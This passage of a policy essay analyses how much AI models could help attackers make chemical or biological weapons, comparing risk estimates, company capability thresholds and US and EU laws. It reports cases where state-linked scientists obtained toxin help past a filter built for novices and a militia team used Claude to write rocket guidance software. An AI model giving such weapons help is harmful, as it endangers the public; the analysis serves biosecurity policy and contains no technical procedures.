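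The cases show a weakness in safeguards designed around novices. Anthropic's filter let the two toxin projects through largely unimpeded, as intended, because it is designed to keep beginners from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. An expert working on something new, with a respectable reason for every question, looks much like any other scientist. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

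None of the five cases involved a terrorist or a lone attacker. This is weak evidence of how often such people try, because Anthropic chose notable examples and didn't publish a count. A novice who openly asks for a weapon is also easier to stop and makes a less interesting case study. But the cases are some evidence that states find these models useful despite what they already know.

### What the third premise has to give up

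Defenders of the premise can reply that a laboratory with trained virologists and high-containment facilities could have written its grant application without Claude, only more slowly. Saving a few days is uplift, but it doesn't create a weapons programme that wouldn't otherwise exist. Deterrence would still restrain the government funding the research. So the number of people who could attack changes much less than it would if a model made novices competent.

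That reply is partly right, but it assumes that all states are like the Soviet Union. A poor government with no weapons programme may have some of the same gaps as Aum, and a model could help it fill them sooner. Even an advanced programme could gain more than time if a model helped it make something worse than existing weapons. Its chance of carrying out an attack might then barely change, but the likely number of deaths would be much higher.

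Non-state actors can also be skilled. A single expert without government backing may be more dangerous, with or without AI, than thousands of novices. Tests on students can't measure how much a model would help such an expert. Partly for this reason, some companies have separate thresholds for skilled or well-resourced attackers.

Some groups don't fit neatly into either category, state or non-state. Anthropic's report describes a team in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. According to Volz, the context makes clear that the team belonged to the Houthis, an Iranian-backed militia that controls territory. The weapons were conventional, and the team's one known test of a guided rocket appears to have failed. But the team already had hardware, a place to test it and a reason to use it, and Claude made up for its shortage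 of programmers. A group like this could gain more from a model than a lone novice or a major power could, and it would have less to fear from retaliation than most governments.

So the premise is sound as a claim about where AI could add the most new attackers, if AI does help novices through the hard steps. It doesn't follow that the next attack will come from a novice, or that helping a state is harmless.

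### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

Two studies have tried to estimate yearly risk from models' abilities. Righetti estimates the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He extends the expected-attacks formula by adding the chance that someone stops the attacker, the chance that a released virus spreads, and the number of deaths if it does.

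In his main scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them write a satisfactory plan of attack. He estimates that, without new precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These death figures are averages over many years without an attack and a rare year with perhaps millions of deaths.

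Righetti's assumptions about three groups of people show where the increase comes from. The last two columns below multiply his figures for the size of each group, the share able to make a virus, and the share of those who would try each year. They leave out the chance that someone is caught or that the virus fails to spread.

| Group | Able to make a virus, without and with AI | Capable people who try, per 1,000 years, without AI | With AI |
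|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates | 20%, 40% | 9 | 18 |
| 20 million people with science or engineering degrees | 1%, 11% | 6 | 132 |
| 200 million others | 0.1%, 1% | 2 | 40 |

AI helps an individual biologist the most here, raising the chance of being able to make a virus by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for a science graduate and less than one for everyone else. But biologists' share of the capable people who try falls from about half to about a tenth. Experts who worry about skilled attackers and those who worry about novices could therefore both be right, because the first group is describing the gain per person and the second the total gain.

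Part of the increase comes from assuming that people outside the expert group become twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, the science graduates' figure would rise to 66, still 11 times the original, instead of 132. The rest of the increase depends on AI making an extra 10% of those graduates capable. No trial has shown this, and Active Site's results make a gain that large unlikely for mid-2025 models.

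Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so the two overlap considerably. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Because they had read his analysis first, their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be.

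The study can't show whether states or non-state actors gain more, because it leaves out states and larger groups like Aum. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to make a difference. He therefore starts from Amodei's third premise and calculates what would follow if models became good enough. He suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from models with these abilities.

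### The 2025 forecasting study

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers more kinds of attacker but a larger disaster. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when the experts were told to assume that language models had reached several stated levels of ability. If these risks stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

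One of the stated abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which the median respondent didn't expect until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that models could already do this.

The test result does not establish that the risk is now 1.5% a year, because the forecast depended on several abilities and the test covered only one. People who imagined a model of the 2030s may also have pictured one that could do much more than pass a virology test. Although models gave good answers sooner than forecasters expected, both experts and forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial.

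The study's fivefold increase and Righetti's sevenfold increase measure different things. Righetti's figures cover only lone attackers and include much smaller epidemics. "Human-caused" could also include a laboratory accident, which has nothing to do with an attacker's motives. Both sets of numbers rest mainly on expert judgement about an event with no clear precedent, so they are more useful for comparing scenarios than for estimating how likely an epidemic is.

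The most important comparison for policy is with a third scenario, in which models have the same abilities but developers add safeguards and the law requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In this scenario, the median expert's estimate fell to 0.4%, close to where it started. The experts judged the two measures together, so their estimates don't show how much of the protection would come from each.

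## How the threshold is written into company policies and laws

Companies have to decide which models need stronger safeguards long before anyone can reliably quantify the risk. Several do this with capability thresholds, which Anthropic describes as "if-then" commitments. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since set their own thresholds. The wording of each threshold determines how much help a model must give, and to whom, to count as dangerous, such as a little help to a science graduate or a lot of help to a government laboratory.

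### Who, what, compared with what, and how much

A usable threshold has to specify who gets the help, what the model helps them do, what they could have done without it, and how much difference the model makes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) settles all four in one sentence. A model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Alongside the threshold, OpenAI names the danger as more frequent terrorism "by non-state actors", so the policy of Amodei's main rival company shares his conclusion.

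In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic sets its lower threshold at models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. Its system cards call this level CB-1, for chemical and biological, and use CB-2 for a higher level that covers novel weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework have similar thresholds. The table gives DeepMind's wording from September 2025 and Meta's from February 2025.

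| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Baseline | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or getting a known chemical or biological weapon, and deploying it | None in the wording | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | A novel weapon, from design to release | A world with only the AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
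| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full production of a biological one | None in the wording | Enables the expert, or does the work itself |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | CBRN attack scenarios chosen by the company | None in the wording | Adds expected harm on a severe scale |
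| Meta | Attackers with low or moderate skill | Known chemical and biological weapons | Existing tools and resources | Significant uplift, or enough to carry out the attack |

The lower thresholds cover different parts of the chain, though they look alike. OpenAI's High level requires only that a novice could create the threat, while CB-1 also includes deploying it. A model that could help a novice make a finished substance but not deploy it would reach High, but Anthropic could argue that it fell short of CB-1. Neither wording clearly covers a model that helps mainly with the logistics of an attack, which was Aum Shinrikyo's weakness in Tokyo.

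The companies' policies also address different disasters. OpenAI's framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while CB-2 covers events at least as bad as COVID-19.

None of the thresholds puts a number on the amount of help. Companies decide for themselves what "significantly" and "meaningful" mean, and AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it isn't clear which capability the High level for biology and chemistry describes. The word "enables" would cover a model that enabled one novice in ten thousand or half of all novices. Anthropic used a figure in its 2025 trial, an uplift of 2.8 times, but that figure isn't part of its policy, and the company can change it without changing the threshold.

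### Tools from 2021 and a promised rewrite

The 2021 baseline keeps OpenAI's threshold from drifting, and the company uses the same date when it decides which dangers to track. A danger has to be "net new", meaning that the outcome wasn't possible with existing tools, for example those of 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The phrase "by that threat actor" matters most here, because a model that lets a novice make a biological weapon creates a net new danger if a novice couldn't have made one in 2021, even though a government could have. OpenAI says its criteria draw partly on Meta's framework.

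Anthropic uses more than one baseline. For CB-2, the baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. For known weapons, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes help that goes well beyond what is "currently available on the public internet". Because of the word "currently", that baseline can rise as AI-written material spreads online. The gap between 2021 and 2023 probably matters less, because the trials published in early 2024 found that the models of 2023 gave little or no measurable help beyond what the internet provided.

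OpenAI may change its comparison. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level in cybersecurity. Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A day before Constantin's report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on a Russian technology site, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work on biological and other extreme risks among other departments.

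OpenAI kept using the framework anyway, and judged its new model against it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. In November it published safeguards for models during research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains such models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. These safeguards cover how to contain a model, not how much biological help is too much, so the 2021 comparison still seems to be in force. If the rewrite moved the comparison to 2025, every model would look less dangerous even though none had changed.

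### From CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has changed its higher threshold much more than its lower one. The lower one, formerly called CBRN-3, already covered help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic added the higher one, CBRN-4, in March 2025 for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and reworded the higher threshold again in May.

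| Policy | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds and CBRN weapons | State programmes with moderate resources |
| February 2026 | The same people and known chemical or biological weapons | Attackers with moderate resources, such as expert-backed teams, and novel weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Unchanged | A well-resourced team using the model in place of a top specialist, and novel weapons as damaging as COVID-19 or worse |

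The 2025 thresholds divided attackers into people with a science degree and governments, while the current ones mainly divide weapons into known and novel. A government that used Claude to speed up work on a known weapon would have fitted the wording of CBRN-4, but it fits neither level now. A rich cult didn't count as a state programme under the 2025 thresholds, but it could well count as a "well-resourced team" under the current ones. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates, and Aum had the money and some of the training.

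This is an improvement in one respect, because whether an actor is a state has historically been a poor guide to its skill. But it leaves out the lone expert who wants to make a known weapon. That expert has too much training for CB-1 and is not attempting anything novel enough for CB-2. The omission matters less in practice, because the safeguards Anthropic adds at CB-1 block dangerous answers about known weapons for ordinary users, whatever their training. It matters more for states. In the September 2026 cases, scientists on state-supported projects got help with toxins because Anthropic had built its filter mainly to stop beginners.

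Anthropic described the May change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but it seems to have widened the threshold in one way and narrowed it in another. The harm no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, so more weapons count. But a model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of one of a few hundred specialists worldwide. A model that made a competent team twice as fast might have met the February wording but would probably not meet the May wording.

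Weeks later Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, partly because of the model's weak strategic judgement. That is a stronger reason under the new wording than under the old. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the text to get this result, but outsiders could judge this better if the company had published its assessment under both wordings.

The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed too. Anthropic once promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit" to following alone. It still plans to keep strong protections for models at CB-1 and to extend them to more uses at CB-2. OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper at the top level, where the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

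### The attackers Anthropic has in mind

Both companies have narrowed their focus to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that this is because radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on access to materials than on knowledge, though it still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. OpenAI's work on nuclear and radiological dangers is limited to research for now. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

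For known weapons, Anthropic worries about individuals or small groups with modest means who want to commit mass murder. It prioritizes diseases that could cause a pandemic because it thinks a chemical catastrophe of similar size would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to notice.

Anthropic expects that making a biological weapon would take months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. It therefore worries most about methods of defeating its safeguards that work on every question in the subject without making the answers worse. A method that works only briefly, or makes the model less accurate, would be much less useful for such a long project.

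The priority depends on a guess about how attackers would behave. Anthropic accepts that a novice might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without the model. Its filters are also meant to block short exchanges, but it is less confident in them if short exchanges are enough. No published trial has directly tested whether they are. The laboratory evidence gives some support to Anthropic's guess, because novices ran into one problem after another over eight weeks, and a plan written on the first day could not have covered them all.

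For novel weapons, Anthropic considers programmes with moderate resources, including secret ones that break international treaties. To cause harm, such a programme would have to try to develop a weapon of unprecedented danger, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. Anthropic finds each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

Even so, Anthropic rated the remaining danger from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the danger from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating for known weapons was lower partly because Anthropic already had filters against them. For novel weapons, the only measure it listed in February was to keep monitoring what its models could do. If the ratings are right, well-resourced attackers accounted for more of the remaining risk than the novices Anthropic had designed its safeguards to stop.

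### "Cannot rule out" and "shown"

Companies started to treat these thresholds as reached in 2025.

| Date | Model | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could no longer rule out the lower threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI treated it as High, without "definitive evidence" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Potentially" at CB-1, with high uncertainty |
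| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Not at CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | At CB-1 but not CB-2 |

Both of the 2025 decisions were precautions, and neither was a finding that a novice could make a weapon.

A company may say it "cannot rule out" a danger because its model has become more capable, or because its tests are too small or too easy to settle the matter. Anthropic did rule out the danger for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released together with Opus 4. In the weapons-planning trial, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, and the control group scored 25%, plus or minus 13. The ratio was 1.7, comfortably below the 2.8 that Anthropic had chosen as its marker. But if the margins describe the uncertainty in each average, the true ratio could have been as high as 4.4 (53 ÷ 12), so the trial alone couldn't rule out the danger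 from Sonnet 4 either.

Anthropic had other grounds for clearing Sonnet 4. Specialists who questioned both models found it clearly weaker, and it scored about 0.64 on a long virology task, below Anthropic's limit of 0.8. The decision was reasonable, but Anthropic had to weigh several pieces of evidence because no single measurement was enough.

OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that most of these tests can provide reassurance that a model is below a threshold but can't show that it has reached one. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had.

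A company can still move from being unable to rule out a capability to concluding that a model has it, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By 1 September it had run more tests and stated that the model met the threshold. This is easier in cybersecurity because a tester can let a model attack a practice system and see whether it gets in, while nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

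Anthropic also has less reason to keep measuring novice uplift once the stronger safeguards are in place. Since Opus 4, it has required them for every model of similar or greater general ability, and it saves its expensive weapons-planning trials for weaker models that may not need them. The trial result listed for Opus 4.6 in the risk report is actually from Opus 4. This is a sensible use of money, since another trial wouldn't change the safeguards, but the public learns least about how much the most capable models help novices.

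The evidence that models have crossed CB-1 may have become stronger with Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the model's system card, lists the threshold as "likely crossed", partly because the model's specific advice saves even experts substantial time. That ability is worrying, but CB-1 concerns help to people who, unlike those experts, could not already do the work.

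### What the laws do with public information

California's first attempt at a law on these risks was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harm", including mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. The bill excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources.

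This exclusion was fairly careful because it referred to an ordinary person. Material that only a trained virologist would know how to find might not qualify as public, even if every page of it was online. But the other sources could be anything except a model covered by the bill, including a smaller AI model. If a small model gave the same answer, the developer of a large one could have called the information public.

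SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, for example if a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

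The new wording closes the loophole for smaller AI models, since nearly all of those are foundation models too. It also shifts the focus from the reader to the text. A paragraph copied from a textbook is plainly excluded, but a plan that a model assembled from 50 papers and fitted to one person's equipment probably isn't, because nothing substantially similar exists elsewhere. A developer could still argue that each fact in the plan is public in much the same form. The law doesn't settle whether "information" means the separate facts or the finished answer, which is the old dispute about classifying compilations.

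New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered deaths and injuries from CBRN weapons and had no exclusion for public information. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law and appear to have added the exclusion.

By contrast, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has no exception for public facts. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code covers the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", a phrase that OpenAI repeats in its governance framework. A model can lower a barrier with public information if it makes the information much easier to find and use, so the Code covers help with assembling it, and no one has to decide what counts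 as public. A regulator still needs a baseline, however, to know how much a model lowers the barrier.

In its June 2026 proposal for US federal law, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53, so Congress would probably copy that law's exclusion if it took the advice. The proposal lists biological weapons among the risks that developers should have to test for, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which makes it narrower than both SB 53 and Anthropic's own policy.

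### How well the threshold works as a rule

The best argument for the threshold is that a rule against any fact that could contribute to a weapon would cover a large part of chemistry, microbiology and medicine, and would hinder students and researchers far more than attackers. The companies set the threshold at significant help with a whole weapon, which leaves nearly all of that science unrestricted.

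The threshold protects ordinary science well while models remain below it, but less well once they reach it, because the filters then apply to almost every user. Anthropic describes the range of topics they block as quite broad and therefore exempts some customers after checking them by hand. In February 2026, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and users with American security clearances could work without the filters on classified networks. A university laboratory without such an arrangement has more difficulty using these models for its research.

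The rule is also hard to apply. Anthropic says in its risk report that it doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be, that experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and that its tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Even a perfectly honest company with unlimited money would face these problems. Reaching the threshold is therefore a reason to act before anyone knows whether the danger is real. That is a reasonable way to handle a possible catastrophe, provided nobody later cites reaching the threshold as proof of the danger.

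Companies can avoid the rule by measuring a model's added risk against a baseline that includes the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic uses this comparison to partly justify a release, it has to describe those competitors and get its board's approval. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. These checks are useful because every company could make the same argument at once, but they apply only to Anthropic, which can change them.

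A more basic weakness is that the rule may not cover a model that assembles public facts. OpenAI's governance framework divides CBRN ability into three tiers, and the second and third repeat the High and Critical thresholds. The lowest tier covers models that offer little advantage over a search engine or give experts minor help. OpenAI's examples include gathering public information within one field, troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance.

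Those examples are hard to reconcile with the evidence. If SecureBio is right, a model could help a beginner in the laboratory most with common failures, and a search engine doesn't provide a set of steps in the right order. The second tier covers expert-like help that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet, so a capable model should end up there anyway. But a company that wanted to keep a model in the lowest tier could cite the examples to justify that.

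OpenAI's "net new" test is a better way to treat public information because it depends on what a particular kind of attacker could already do without AI. Lawmakers could write their exclusions the same way, exempting a fact if the person who received it could have found and used it without AI. This would protect textbooks and encyclopaedia articles. If a model gave a novice an answer that only a specialist could have put together from public sources, that answer would not be exempt. Regulators would need evidence about what novices can do with a search engine, which the trials of the past three years have started to provide.
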